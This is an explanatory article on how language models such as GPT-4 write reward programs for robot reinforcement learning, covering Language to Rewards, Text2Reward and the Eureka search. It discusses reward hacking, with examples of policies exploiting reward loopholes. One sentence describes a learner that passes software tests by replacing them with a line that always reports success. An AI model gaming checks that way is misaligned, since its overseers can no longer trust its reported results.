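# Language models that write reward code for reinforcement learning

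## Reward functions and the problem of designing them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the program receives after each action, computed by a reward function that a person usually has to write by hand. Robotics researchers use reinforcement learning to train controllers for walking, grasping and flying, mostly in simulation, where a robot can fall many times without breaking. Since 2023, several research groups have used large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 to write reward functions. The model reads a description of the task and writes the reward function as a program. The researchers train a controller with it, and the model then revises the program based on the results.

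### The training loop

Suppose a robot arm has to push a cube to a marked spot on a table. A simulator tracks the *state*, here the positions and velocities of the arm's joints and of the cube. Twenty times a second, the controller receives the robot's observations and outputs an *action*, a command to each motor. The simulator then computes the next state, and the reward function returns a number for the step. After ten seconds, or 200 steps, the attempt (an *episode*) ends, and the arm and the cube return to their starting positions.

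The controller is called the *policy*. It is usually a neural network that maps observations to actions, and at first its actions are random. A learning algorithm, such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), repeatedly adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The algorithm tries to increase the discounted sum of rewards over the episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, often 0.99, makes earlier rewards count more than later ones. A *training run* is one complete training of a policy with one reward function, and for a robot task it can take millions of simulated steps.

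The simplest reward for the cube task pays only for success, with distances in metres:

```python
def sparse_reward(cube_pos, target_pos):
    return 1.0 if distance(cube_pos, target_pos) < 0.02 else 0.0
```

This is a *sparse reward*. A *shaped reward* also pays for partial progress, so that learning can start:

```python
def shaped_reward(hand_pos, cube_pos, target_pos, action):
    reach  = exp(-5.0 * distance(hand_pos, cube_pos))
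    push   = exp(-5.0 * distance(cube_pos, target_pos))
    energy = sum(a * a for a in action)
    return 0.3 * reach + 1.0 * push - 0.01 * energy
```

`reach`, `push` and `energy` are *reward terms*, and the numbers in the last line are their weights. A reward function written as executable code is a *reward program*.

### The reward design problem

Neither program says how good the finished controller is. For that one needs a separate measure, for instance the share of test episodes in which the cube ends up within 2 cm of the spot. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, built a framework on this separation, and Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, adapted a 2010 version of it to rewards written by a language model. A reward design problem, in their statement, has four parts:

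- a world model M, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions and a rule for how actions change states;
- a space 𝓡 of reward functions to choose from;
- a learning algorithm A_M, which takes a reward function R and returns the policy that results from training with R in M;
- a *task score* F (the papers call it the fitness function), which gives any policy a single number.

The aim is the reward function whose trained policy scores highest:

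R* = arg max F(A_M(R)), over all R in 𝓡.

R scores single steps, and the learning algorithm uses it throughout training. F scores a whole policy, and in this setting the designer can only query it, by submitting a policy and receiving a score. To find out how good a candidate R is, the designer therefore has to train a policy with it and query F.

Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo (2026), in *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks*, apply the same definition outside robotics, to 140 satellites that pass data packets to one another. Their main measure of F is goodput, the amount of data that reaches its destination per second, while R scores each forwarding decision. Their case also shows that F is an estimate. They stopped searching once a generated reward beat the expert's in very short training runs. In a later, longer test, the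 two rewards they had picked led to about 3 and 9 per cent lower goodput than the expert's, though these gaps were smaller than the spread between repeated runs.

Setting R equal to F would be enough if the learning algorithm always found the best possible policy and F could be given as a reward at each step. Real learners have limited time and explore badly, and a different R can make up for that. Singh, Lewis and colleagues showed this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, using a small grid world with two boxes. The agent could eat only by opening a closed box and eating on the very next step, and F counted meals over its lifetime. They tried 54,000 reward functions. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function there gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step in most situations but −0.01 when it had just opened a box. Agents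 trained with it learned the way to the boxes before there was food in them, and ate more over their lifetimes than agents whose reward depended on food alone. Some other reward functions made the agent keep the boxes open even more often, but it ate less.

(In that experiment F covered everything the agent did while learning. Ma and colleagues apply F to the trained policy, which is the usual practice in robotics, since nobody minds how often a simulated arm misses.)

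### Why good rewards are hard to write

With a sparse reward, an untrained arm waves about, almost never brings the cube to the spot, and scores zero in episode after episode, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) describes the same problem for a simulated humanoid that has to stand up, reaching a height of about 1.4 metres. Few policies reached that height. Many levelled off at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably because they had learned to sit up or to rise to one knee. These are useful steps towards standing, but a sparse reward gives them zero, the same as lying flat.

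A shaped reward gives frequent feedback, but it may encourage the wrong behaviour. Suppose the simulator ends the episode as soon as the cube comes within 2 cm of the target. A policy can push the cube to within 3 cm and hold it there. With the hand 4 cm from the cube's centre, the shaped reward above gives about 0.25 for `reach` and 0.86 for `push` on every step, less a little for energy. A policy that completes the task at step 60 misses 140 such steps, which would add about 150 points before discounting. Holding the cube just short of the target therefore gets more reward than completing the task, even though its task score is zero. The designer can add a bonus for success, but must then guess how large to make it.

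*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy earns high reward through behaviour that its designers did not want. It also occurs outside robotics. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a learner that is rewarded for writing software that passes its tests, and can score highly by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success.

A shaping term leaves the best policy unchanged if it rewards only the change in some measure of progress Φ from one step to the next, in the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A cube left in place then earns no further reward from it. But people seldom shape rewards this way, and Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, warn that ad hoc shaping is likely to change which policy is best.

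They also asked 24 people who had recently designed a reward function how they did it. Of these, 92 per cent had used trial and error, which meant writing a reward, training an agent, looking at the result and changing the reward. This figure is often cited with a second one from the same survey, which Ma and colleagues give as 89 per cent who say that their rewards are sub-optimal. That doesn't quite match the survey's results. Four of the 24 reported no suboptimal behaviour after training, which leaves at most 83 per cent who did, and the question was about the agent's behaviour rather than the quality of the reward. Seven respondents had caught an agent using a loophole in their reward function. The sample is small, but nothing in it suggests that experts can design rewards reliably.

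In a controlled study in the same paper, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, 17 of them doctoral students, an hour with a grid world called Hungry Thirsty. The agent must spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. A reward function for this task has only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Still, 53 per cent of participants submitted a reward function whose best policy fails the task in at least some layouts. One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, which sounds right, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. With those numbers, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink for ever. Most participants (83 per cent) had ranked the four situations by how good each one looked, but the learning algorithm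 adds up reward over time, and the parked cube comes from the same mistake. Nearly all participants also shaped their rewards, although the available algorithms could have learned this task from the sparse reward.

The formula for R* includes the learning algorithm A_M, so the best reward may change when the algorithm does. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the functions by task score, once with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and once with γ = 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Changing the algorithm could have as large an effect. One reward function reached an average score of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. The gap was smaller but still wide in thirty further runs of each. These results come from one toy task, and the effect may be weaker on a real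 robot problem. Still, a finding that one reward is better than another applies primarily to the learning algorithm and settings used in the experiment.

### Learned reward models

Instead of writing the reward themselves, researchers can train a neural network, called a *learned reward model*, to output it based on human judgements or demonstrations. With judgements, people watch two short clips of behaviour and pick the better one, and the network learns to give the preferred clip the higher total reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm uses an expert's demonstrations to look for a reward function that would make the expert's behaviour the best choice.

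Ma and colleagues object that inverse reinforcement learning requires expert demonstrations, which are expensive to collect, and produces a black-box reward. Nobody can read a trained network the way they can read a term like `0.3 * reach`. But readable reward code can still contain a loophole, as the shaped reward for the cube did. Learning the reward doesn't prevent hacking either, because a policy can exploit any region where the network's output differs from human judgement.

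### What the simulator knows and the robot does not

The reward programs above read `cube_pos` directly from the simulator. *Simulator state* means the exact positions, velocities and contacts available from a simulator. A real robot has to estimate the cube's position from camera images. *Privileged state* is the part of simulator state that is available in training but not from the real robot's sensors, such as the exact velocity of an object in the robot's grip or the force at each point of contact.

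A reward program can use privileged state freely because it runs only during training and the finished policy never calls it. The policy can use only inputs available on the robot, so a network that takes the cube's exact position as an input will not run on a robot without access to that position.

Engineers often get around the difficulty with *teacher-student training*. They first use reinforcement learning in simulation to train a teacher policy whose inputs include privileged state. Then they train a second policy, the student, to reproduce the teacher's actions using only what the real sensors provide, often as a short history of readings from which it can infer some of what is missing. The student, which runs on the robot, learns by imitation and needs no reward function, so the reward program's strengths and flaws reach the robot through the teacher.

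### Automated search before language models

If F can score any policy, a computer can do the trial and error. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) kept a population of small programs, scored them, and made new ones by randomly altering and recombining the better ones. They found reward functions that helped agents learn better than the task's natural reward did.

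Faust and colleagues' AutoRL searched a narrower space with far more computing power. For each of four simulated tasks, it kept the three or four reward terms of the standard benchmark, such as forward speed, a penalty for effort and a bonus for staying alive, and searched only over their weights. It started 100 training runs in parallel with random weights and scored each finished policy on 50 episodes. It then used a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next weights to try, up to 1,000 training runs in all. On the hardest task, a running humanoid trained with the algorithm SAC, tuning the reward weights gave a result 489 per cent better than tuning SAC's own settings with the same kind of search.

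AutoRL required a lot of computation. With SAC, each training run took 2 million simulated steps, so a full search to set three or four numbers took 2 billion. AutoRL could not add a reward term that nobody had thought of, and any fault in F, the score it was maximising, carried over to the policies it produced. When Faust and colleagues used the benchmark's standard score as F for a humanoid that has to stand up, the search produced the only policy that stood fully upright, but that policy then repeatedly fell down and got up again. When they used height alone as F, no policy stood up fully.

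AutoRL searched over the weights in reward templates that people had supplied, while genetic programming made random edits to the reward program itself. Ma and colleagues describe the early searches as confined to template parameters, which is accurate only for AutoRL. Neither method could draw on the meaning of a sentence like "push the cube to the marked spot", or on the likelihood that a variable called `cube_pos` is relevant to it. Eureka, the system of Ma and colleagues, keeps the cycle of proposing a reward, training with it and scoring the policy, but has a language model write the proposals.

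## Language to Rewards and Text2Reward: from templates to free-form reward programs

In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) wrote a fixed set of reward terms themselves and asked GPT-4 only to choose among them and set their targets. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a short description of the simulator and let it write the whole reward program.

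### Language to Rewards

People usually tell a robot what to achieve ("stand up") rather than how much torque to apply at each joint, and text of the second kind is rare in a language model's training data. Yu and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, therefore used the reward as the link between an instruction and the motors. Their reward always has the form

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ)),

where s is the state and a the action. Each *residual* rᵢ measures how far the robot is from one target. For the height of the torso it is h − ψ, the current height minus the desired one. The function nᵢ turns the residual into a penalty that is smallest at zero (in the experiments, its square), and wᵢ is the weight. The researchers wrote eleven kinds of residual for a four-legged robot, including its heading, tilt, speed and foot positions, and five for a robot arm with a human-like hand. They also chose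 default weights that gave the terms about the same magnitude. GPT-4 sets the targets ψ and can switch a term off.

Language to Rewards prompts GPT-4 in two stages. The first prompt contains a template, with some optional lines, that describes a movement in ordinary sentences. GPT-4 fills the gaps in the template with numbers or with names from a list. In the second stage, GPT-4 receives a list of the functions that set the reward terms and one example answer, and must turn the description into calls to those functions without inventing new ones.

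Take the instruction "Turn on the faucet". Yu and colleagues print the code that came out of the second stage but not the description that went into it. Filling in their template to match the code gives:

```
The manipulator's palm should move close to faucet_handle.
object1=faucet_handle should be close to object2=nothing.
object3=faucet needs to be open.
```

The second stage turns this into code (comments added here):

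```python
reset_reward()                                    # clear the previous task
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "faucet_handle")   # bring the hand to the handle
set_joint_fraction_reward("faucet", 1)            # 0 is shut, 1 is fully open
execute_plan(2)                                   # move for two seconds
```

With the default weights, the reward is −5d² − 10(1 − q)², where d is the distance from palm to handle and q is how far the faucet is open.

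This reward goes to MuJoCo MPC, which plans movements in real time by *model predictive control*, so no policy is trained. At each control step, the planner simulates sequences of actions a short way into the future and looks for the one with the highest total reward. The robot carries out the first action, and the planner starts again from the new state. The user sees the result at once and can correct it, but the system needs a working simulation of the robot and the objects around it whenever the robot moves.

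Yu and colleagues also ran the system without the first stage to see what it contributes. For the faucet, GPT-4 then wrote a single reward term, for the faucet being open, and left out the hand. It often made the same mistake with the drawer. Such a reward gives the planner little guidance, because moving the hand towards the handle does not increase the reward. The researchers attribute the template's benefit to the knowledge of movement it draws out of the language model. But the template requires the line about the palm, so in these two cases they had already supplied the missing step.

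The tests covered nine tasks on the simulated four-legged robot, such as sitting down, rolling over and standing on two legs, and eight on the simulated arm, such as opening a drawer or lifting an object to half a metre. For each task, GPT-4 wrote ten reward programs, and the planner ran each one 50 times. The main baseline was Code as Policies, an earlier method in which the language model writes programs that call ready-made skills. The researchers gave it three movement skills per robot, such as walking at a set speed or moving the palm to a set position. Language to Rewards solved 90 per cent of the tasks, compared with 50 per cent for the baseline. Its success rate was significantly higher than the baseline's on 11 of the 17 tasks and similar on the rest. The baseline did well when a task matched one of its skills, so a richer set of skills might have narrowed the gap.

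With a suitable reward, the planner almost always succeeded on most tasks. It was less consistent on tasks that needed quick or precise movement, such as standing on two legs or setting a banana upright.

A user can also build up a behaviour over several instructions. Getting the four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk took four instructions. In the third, the user asked for a moonwalk and got the wrong movement, so in the fourth the user explained that the robot should travel backwards while its feet swing as if it were walking forwards. Putting an apple in a drawer also took four instructions: open the drawer, put the apple in, let go and move the hand away, and close the drawer. GPT-4 wrote a new reward of one to three terms for each.

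On a real mobile robot with an arm, the system pushed and grasped objects on a table. A camera-based detector estimated the objects' positions for the planner. In simulation the planner had found movements too fast for real hardware, so the researchers hand-wrote an extra reward term to penalise high speeds and abrupt handling. They show the two tasks in pictures and videos but give no success rates, so the test shows only that the method can work on a real arm.

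### Text2Reward

Xie and colleagues train policies with PPO or SAC instead of using a planner. They describe the simulator to GPT-4 as a set of Python classes. A shortened version for tasks with cubes looks like this:

```python
class BaseEnv:
    self.cubeA : RigidObject
    self.robot : PandaRobot

class PandaRobot:
    self.ee_pose : ObjectPose        # where the gripper is
    self.gripper_openness : float    # between 0 and 1
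    def check_grasp(self, obj) -> bool

class RigidObject:
    self.pose : ObjectPose           # position and orientation
    def check_static(self) -> bool   # True if the object is at rest
```

Someone who knows the simulator has to write this description, but one description can serve many tasks. It gives GPT-4 the name and value type of each variable and function, but not the code behind them. For objects with complicated shapes, such as chairs, it includes a function that returns a cloud of points on the object's surface.

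The rest of the prompt lists the usual parts of a reward for handling objects, beginning with the distance between gripper and object, and suggests nested if-else statements for tasks with several stages. So although GPT-4 writes the program freely, a person has again told it to reward moving the gripper toward the object.

In *zero-shot* generation, GPT-4 gets only this prompt and the instruction. In *few-shot* generation, it also gets one worked example from a library of instructions paired with reward programs known to work. The system picks the pair whose instruction is most similar to the new one. The researchers removed the expert's solution to the task being attempted from the library.

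Xie and colleagues checked 100 zero-shot and 100 few-shot programs and found errors in 13 per cent and 10 per cent of them, respectively. Most of these programs used a variable that did not exist or that belonged to a different class. Text2Reward therefore runs each program, returns any error message to GPT-4 and repeats this until the program runs, which brought the error rate close to zero. This process catches mistakes such as wrong variable names, but it does not detect a poor reward in a program that runs without errors.

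Here is the structure of the few-shot reward for lifting a cube by 0.2 metres, with names shortened:

```python
def compute_dense_reward(self, action):
    if cube_bottom >= goal_height and robot_still:
        return 5.0                                            # success
    reward = 1 - tanh(5 * distance(gripper, cube))            # reach
    if grasped:
        reward += 1.0                                         # grasp
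        reward += 1 - tanh(5 * abs(goal_height - cube_bottom))  # lift
    return reward
```

The reach term is 1 when the gripper is at the cube, about 0.54 at a distance of 10 cm and almost nothing at half a metre. The grasp term adds 1 when the simulator reports a proper grip. The lift term rises towards 1 as the cube approaches the target height, but it counts only during a grasp, so the policy gets no lift reward for knocking the cube into the air. The reward for success, which also requires the robot's joints to be nearly still, is 5. The other terms add up to at most 3, so as long as the episode continues after success, a policy cannot get more reward by stopping just short of the goal, unlike with the parked cube in the previous section.

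The zero-shot reward for the same task has no stages and instead adds weighted terms for distance, grasp and height at every step, along with a small penalty for large actions. Xie and colleagues think clearer stages are one reason few-shot rewards generally worked better. But an example can also lead the model to write a worse reward. For turning a faucet, the few-shot reward gives credit for turning the handle only while the robot grasps it. The zero-shot reward gives credit however the handle is turned, so the robot could push it with one side of the gripper, which was easier to learn.

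The numbers in the lifting reward probably came from the example as well. In the benchmark's human-written reward for Pick Cube, a closely related task, success also gives 5 and a grasp 1, and the two tanh terms have the same form. Likewise, GPT-4's few-shot reward for Pick Cube gives 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp, exactly the values in the human-written reward for Lift Cube. This generated reward did better than the human-written one for Pick Cube. Xie and colleagues conclude that language models can tune such weights, but copying from the example is a simpler explanation.

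Text2Reward compared its generated rewards with the human-written rewards supplied with two benchmarks, on ten manipulation tasks from Meta-World and seven from ManiSkill2. On 13 of the 17 tasks, policies trained with the generated rewards reached similar or better success rates and learned about as fast or faster. On four of the 17, they beat the human-written reward on success rate or learning speed. The researchers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings for the human-written rewards and kept them fixed for the generated ones. This should have favoured the human-written rewards, because how well a reward works depends strongly on those settings.

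Text2Reward also taught six movements, including front flips, back flips and waving a leg, to two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". There were no human-written rewards to compare with, so the authors watched 100 attempts per task and judged them by eye. Success rates ranged from 94 to 100 per cent. GPT-4 also wrote better rewards than the open models Llama 2 and Code Llama on most of the Meta-World tasks they tried.

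### Revision after a failure

When a trained policy fails, a person watches videos of it and describes the problem. GPT-4 then writes a new reward, given its previous code, this description and a request for improvement. In one example, the robot had to place cube A on cube B and let go. The first policy stacked the cube but kept hold of it. The reward for letting go was 5 per step, compared with about 3 for holding the cube in place, but the policy received the 5 only if the cube was at rest. If letting go disturbed the cube, the policy received at most 1 for that step. This apparently kept it from learning to let go.

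After feedback that the robot should release the cube, GPT-4 changed the reward to give 5 for a stacked cube at rest, even if the gripper still held it, and 10 once the robot let go. The robot then succeeded some of the time. After a second round of feedback, GPT-4 added more terms, including one for how far the gripper was open. Across three few-shot programs, the two rounds raised the success rate from about 0% to about 100%. The improvement was smaller when starting from zero-shot programs.

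User feedback can also clarify an ambiguous instruction. After giving the instruction "control the Ant to lie down" and watching the result, the user specified which way up the body should be and got a policy that produced that position.

Xie and colleagues present this as a method for users without technical training, but in these experiments they gave the feedback themselves. They saw the videos and learning curves but not the code. Their second request in the cube example was for a "denser reward", which a layperson is unlikely to ask for. Feedback is also slower than in Language to Rewards because every revision needs a new training run. On a single graphics card, a run took about half an hour for Meta-World and up to ten hours for ManiSkill2.

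A finished Text2Reward policy needs no planner. Policies trained in simulation controlled a real Franka Panda arm, picking up a cube and stacking one cube on another. A depth camera and an image segmentation model supplied estimates of the cubes' positions. The paper provides pictures and videos of the test but no success rates, which are also missing from the test by Yu and colleagues.

### Templates against free-form code

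A template prevents some errors by restricting GPT-4 to existing functions and listed objects. Neither paper compares error rates for the two formats, so the size of this benefit is unclear. Crashes in free-form code proved easy to fix by running the program. The more serious mistake is leaving out the requirement that the hand reach the object. A compulsory line in a template or a sentence of advice in a free-form prompt can prevent it.

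Templates also limit what a reward can express, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Someone has to write a new template for each type of robot, and the reward cannot change over time. To stack a cube, for example, the robot should grip it until it is in place and then open its gripper. A fixed sum of distances and target values cannot reward both in that order. In the drawer example, the user supplied the order by giving one instruction after another. Text2Reward can put the order into the program with an if-statement.

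Xie and colleagues tested the format in two ways. First, they adapted the Language to Rewards prompts to their own training setup. This worked on only two ManiSkill2 tasks, where it matched zero-shot Text2Reward. One obstacle was that the template treats each object as a single point, which is too crude for pushing a chair. Second, they removed every if-else statement from the human-written rewards, leaving a plain sum of terms. These rewards did about as well as zero-shot Text2Reward on lifting a cube, picking up a cube and turning a faucet, but failed on three harder tasks. Because experts had written the terms, GPT-4's choices can't explain the failures. The format may still be less limited than these failures suggest, because the experts had designed the terms to work in stages, and someone trying to write the best plain sum might have chosen different ones.

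Ma and colleagues made a third comparison, using Language to Rewards as a baseline for Eureka, which searches over free-form reward programs. They rebuilt Language to Rewards for 29 tasks in the Isaac Gym simulator and generated 16 rewards in each of five independent runs per task. It performed comparably to Eureka on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or a ball on a table, but fell far behind on tasks with many joints, especially the 20 that use two robot hands. It also trailed Eureka's first round, when both systems had generated the same number of rewards and Eureka had not yet revised any, so the search alone did not cause the gap.

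Two of the rewards show how little the templates allowed. For a humanoid that should run as fast as possible, GPT-4 could set a torso height of 1.1, a speed of 3.6 and an angle to the target of zero. This earned a normalised score of 0.0, where 0 means no better than training directly on the task score and 1 means as good as the human-written reward. For pouring from a kettle into a bucket, GPT-4 wrote six terms that each rewarded bringing two things closer together. One term rewarded moving the kettle's handle towards the bucket's handle, and another rewarded moving the kettle's spout towards the same point. The success rate was 7 per cent.

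Ma and colleagues, who had a competing method, built these templates themselves. They acknowledge that the comparison is difficult because the performance of Language to Rewards depends on how much work people put into its templates and functions. They helped it by basing the functions on terms from the human-written rewards where they could. Other choices probably hurt it. They gave all terms equal weight, whereas Yu and colleagues had balanced theirs by hand. They also used a single template for all 20 two-handed tasks. It included a line for opening scissors to a given angle, but the functions listed in the second prompt could set only distances and matching orientations.

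Like Xie and colleagues, Ma and colleagues replaced the planner with reinforcement learning. A planner can simulate an action's effect before taking it, so it may work with a cruder reward than a policy that learns by trial and error needs. All three comparisons therefore suggest that a fixed sum of simple terms is too limited for training policies on hard tasks. None of them shows how the original system, with its planner and its designers' own templates, would have done on the same tasks.

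## Eureka: how the search over reward programs works

In Text2Reward, a person watches the trained policy and tells GPT-4 what went wrong. Eureka replaces this feedback with numbers from the training run, and it tries many reward programs at once instead of one. GPT-4 writes a batch of programs, each program is used to train a policy, and Eureka selects the program whose policy gets the best task score F. GPT-4 then receives that program and a summary of the policy's training, and writes the next batch.

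### The algorithm

The first prompt contains the task description, part of the simulator's source code and some general instructions. GPT-4 must write a Python function that returns the total reward and a dictionary of each reward term's value. The function may use only variables that exist in the source code. GPT-4 may apply an exponential or similar function to a term to keep its values in a fixed range, but each such term needs its own *temperature*, a named number that sets how sharply the term responds. The prompt includes no example of a finished reward and, unlike Text2Reward's prompt, no advice about the task.

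In simplified form, the search works like this:

```python
def one_search(task, env_code, F, iterations=5, batch=16):
    best_program, best_score = None, -infinity
    previous = ""                                  # nothing to revise yet
    for i in range(iterations):
        prompt = instructions + env_code + task + previous
        programs = [gpt4(prompt) for _ in range(batch)]   # independent samples
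        results = []
        for R in programs:
            if runs_without_error(R):
                log = train_policy(R, F)           # one PPO run, F measured on the way
                results.append((max(log.F), R, log))
        score, R, log = highest(results)
        previous = R + reward_reflection(log)      # replaces the older text
        if score > best_score:
            best_program, best_score = R, score
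    return best_program, best_score

answer = highest(one_search(task, env_code, F) for _ in range(5))
```

One search produces up to 80 programs (5 × 16). Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches per task, each starting from the first prompt, because a single search can get stuck improving a mediocre idea. The five searches produce up to 400 programs per task, and nearly as many training runs if most programs work. AutoRL's maximum number of training runs is more than twice as high.

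Eureka tests each candidate reward program with only one training run. Repeated runs with the same reward can end with quite different scores, so the winner of a batch may be ahead partly by luck. Ma and colleagues trained five new policies with the final program and reported their average score. This makes the published score more reliable, but it can't recover a better program that the search discarded after a bad run.

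### Sampling in batches

When a program fails to run, Eureka relies on the others in the batch, whereas Text2Reward has GPT-4 repair it. If each program fails independently with probability p, the probability that a whole batch of K programs fails is p^K. For a batch of 16, this happens about once in 65,000 batches when p = 0.5, and in about 3 per cent of batches when p = 0.8.

The samples are independent because GPT-4 answers the same prompt 16 times without seeing its other answers. But anything confusing in the prompt raises p for all 16. On every task, the first batch of 16 contained at least one program that ran.

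Reward programs that run can still differ widely in quality. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for systems like Eureka, reports one iteration on a task where a robot arm presses a button. All eight programs in the batch passed the initial checks, but the success rates of the policies they trained ranged from zero to 89 per cent. A system that took the first working program could therefore have ended up with the best or the worst of them.

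However, a batch of 16 programs may contain far fewer than 16 different ideas. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* that earlier methods train a policy with every sample, although the samples are often redundant. Their system compares the reward terms by wording and meaning, and drops programs with the same terms before training starts.

The best way to divide a fixed number of programs between larger batches and more rounds of revision is also unclear. Ma and colleagues got better results from two rounds of 16 than from a single batch of 32. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports mixed results for Eureka on ten Meta-World tasks, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writing 16 reward programs in total. The split made no difference on seven tasks, but a single batch with no feedback did worst on the other three, which included picking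 up an object and inserting a peg.

A single batch of 80 programs had an average success rate about one percentage point higher than Eureka's own schedule of five batches of 16. Most of these tasks were nearly solved after 80 programs, which left little room for feedback to help. On the other three, the single batch scored about four points higher, but that difference is too uncertain to show that either schedule is better. A newer model may also need less revision than GPT-4 did in 2023, since its first attempts are likely to be better.

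### What GPT-4 gets back

After each batch, Eureka writes a *reward reflection* for the winning program, which lists the value of every reward term at about ten points during training, along with its maximum, mean and minimum. It gives the same figures for the task score and episode length.

The task score F alone would show GPT-4 that a policy failed but not why. If a robot hand has to turn a cube, F is zero both when the hand never touches the cube and when it turns the cube but drops it just before the end. GPT-4 may be able to distinguish these cases from the reward terms. The terms also show how well the learning algorithm in use optimizes each of them, which matters because Booth and colleagues found that a reward that works with one algorithm can fail with another.

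Eureka can track the terms only if the program returns them separately. The total alone would not show whether a rise from 10 to 20 came from better balance or from a larger bonus for speed. Designers know the terms in advance when they use templates, but GPT-4 can invent new ones in every program, so the program has to name them.

The feedback prompt then gives three rules for reading the numbers:

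1. If the success rate stays near zero, rewrite the whole reward function.
2. If a term hardly changes during training, the learner is failing to optimise it. Change its scale or temperature, rewrite it, or remove it.
3. If a term is much larger than the others, rescale it.

GPT-4 must go through the existing terms one by one before it writes new code. It usually changes a temperature or weight, changes a term's formula, or adds a term. Ma and colleagues found that scores fell when they gave GPT-4 only the task score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports broader tests that switched 30 design choices on and off across nine tasks and up to three systems. The four choices that clearly helped included a summarised form of the feedback, but not feedback on individual terms. The benefit of listing every term may therefore depend on the model and the task.

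GPT-4's prompt contains only the original instructions, the latest winning program and its reflection. Ma and colleagues kept the prompt short because the model could read only a limited amount of text, and they say this worked well. They compare the approach to other search methods in which each step depends only on the current candidate. But the prompt leaves out programs from two rounds ago, so GPT-4 may repeat a failed idea.

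The search can also move backwards for a while. If the best program in round three scores lower than the best in round two, GPT-4 still revises the one from round three. Eureka saves the round-two program as a possible final answer, but later rounds no longer build on it.

The short memory seems to be the more harmful of these two simplifications. Giving the model a history of four turns was another of the four choices that clearly helped in the 30-way comparison, while always revising the best program found so far gave no clear benefit.

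### A worked example: the running humanoid

Ma and colleagues print the full exchange for one revision. The task is to make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible, and F is its forward speed. In an earlier program, a term called `track_reward` had been zero throughout training. GPT-4 removed it, as the second rule allows, and wrote a reward with two terms (simplified here):

```python
velocity_reward = exp(forward_velocity / 1.0)   # temperature 1.0
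posture_reward  = exp(torso_height / 1.0)       # temperature 1.0
total_reward    = velocity_reward + posture_reward
```

The reward reflection gave values at intervals of 100 training epochs. These are five of the ten readings:

| | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 7th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity term | 1.05 | 6.33 | 66.72 | 148.37 | 204.21 |
| Posture term | 3.26 | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.28 | 3.27 |
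| Task score F | −0.05 | 1.18 | 2.95 | 3.52 | 3.67 |
| Episode length | 32 | 86 | 124 | 135 | 136 |

The highest value of F at any point was 3.79, and this became the program's score. (The reflection lists F under the name `consecutive_successes`, although it is a speed here.)

The posture term supplied about three quarters of the reward at the first reading, but by the last one the velocity term supplied more than 98 per cent. This happened because both terms are exponentials and only speed kept rising. The torso stays about 1.2 metres above the ground, so the posture term stays near e^1.2, or 3.3. With a temperature of 1, each extra metre per second multiplies the velocity term by e, about 2.7.

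If the humanoid is running at 5 metres per second, going 0.1 m/s faster adds e^5.1 − e^5.0 = 15.6 to the reward at each step. Raising the torso from 1.1 to 1.2 metres adds e^1.2 − e^1.1 = 0.32, about a fiftieth as much. Dropping the torso from 1.2 metres to the ground would lower the reward by only 2.3 per step, which a speed gain of less than 0.02 m/s would offset. Once the humanoid can run, its posture therefore has almost no effect on the reward, except that falling may end the episode.

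The exponential also makes the reward favour short bursts of speed over a steady pace with the same average, an effect GPT-4 did not mention. At the last reading, the velocity term averaged 204, although the average speed was 3.67 m/s and e^3.67 is only 39. This is probably because the log averages over many simulated humanoids, and the fastest ones contribute far more than the rest. A runner that spends half its time at 2 m/s and half at 6 m/s gets an average velocity reward of 205 per step, while a runner at a steady 4 m/s gets 55, although the task score F is 4 for both.

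In its reply, GPT-4 noted that the posture values were nearly identical throughout training. It raised both temperatures and added a term for energy use:

```python
velocity_reward = exp(forward_velocity / 5.0)
posture_reward  = exp(torso_height / 10.0)
energy_reward   = -exp(norm(actions) / 5.0)     # larger motor commands cost more
total_reward    = velocity_reward + posture_reward + energy_reward
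```

At 5 m/s, the velocity term is now e¹ = 2.7 instead of 148. The uneven runner gets only about 8 per cent more velocity reward than the steady one, so the reward is much closer to F. The energy term is similar in size, ranging from −1 to about −2.5 if each of the 21 motor commands lies between −1 and 1.

The change did less for posture than GPT-4 claimed. A higher temperature makes a term flatter, and the posture term was already too flat. The difference in its value between a torso at 1.2 metres and one on the ground fell from 2.3 to 0.13. Posture gained some weight relative to velocity, because the velocity term shrank even more. But the posture term is now close to a constant, so it has little effect on what the policy learns. By the second rule, GPT-4 should have made it steeper or removed it.

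The score still rose from 3.79 to 4.37, an increase of 15 per cent. It is unclear from this exchange which change was responsible, because GPT-4 changed three things at once, each score comes from a single training run, and the new program was selected as the best in its batch. The flatter velocity term is a plausible cause, since it removed most of the extra reward for bursts of speed.
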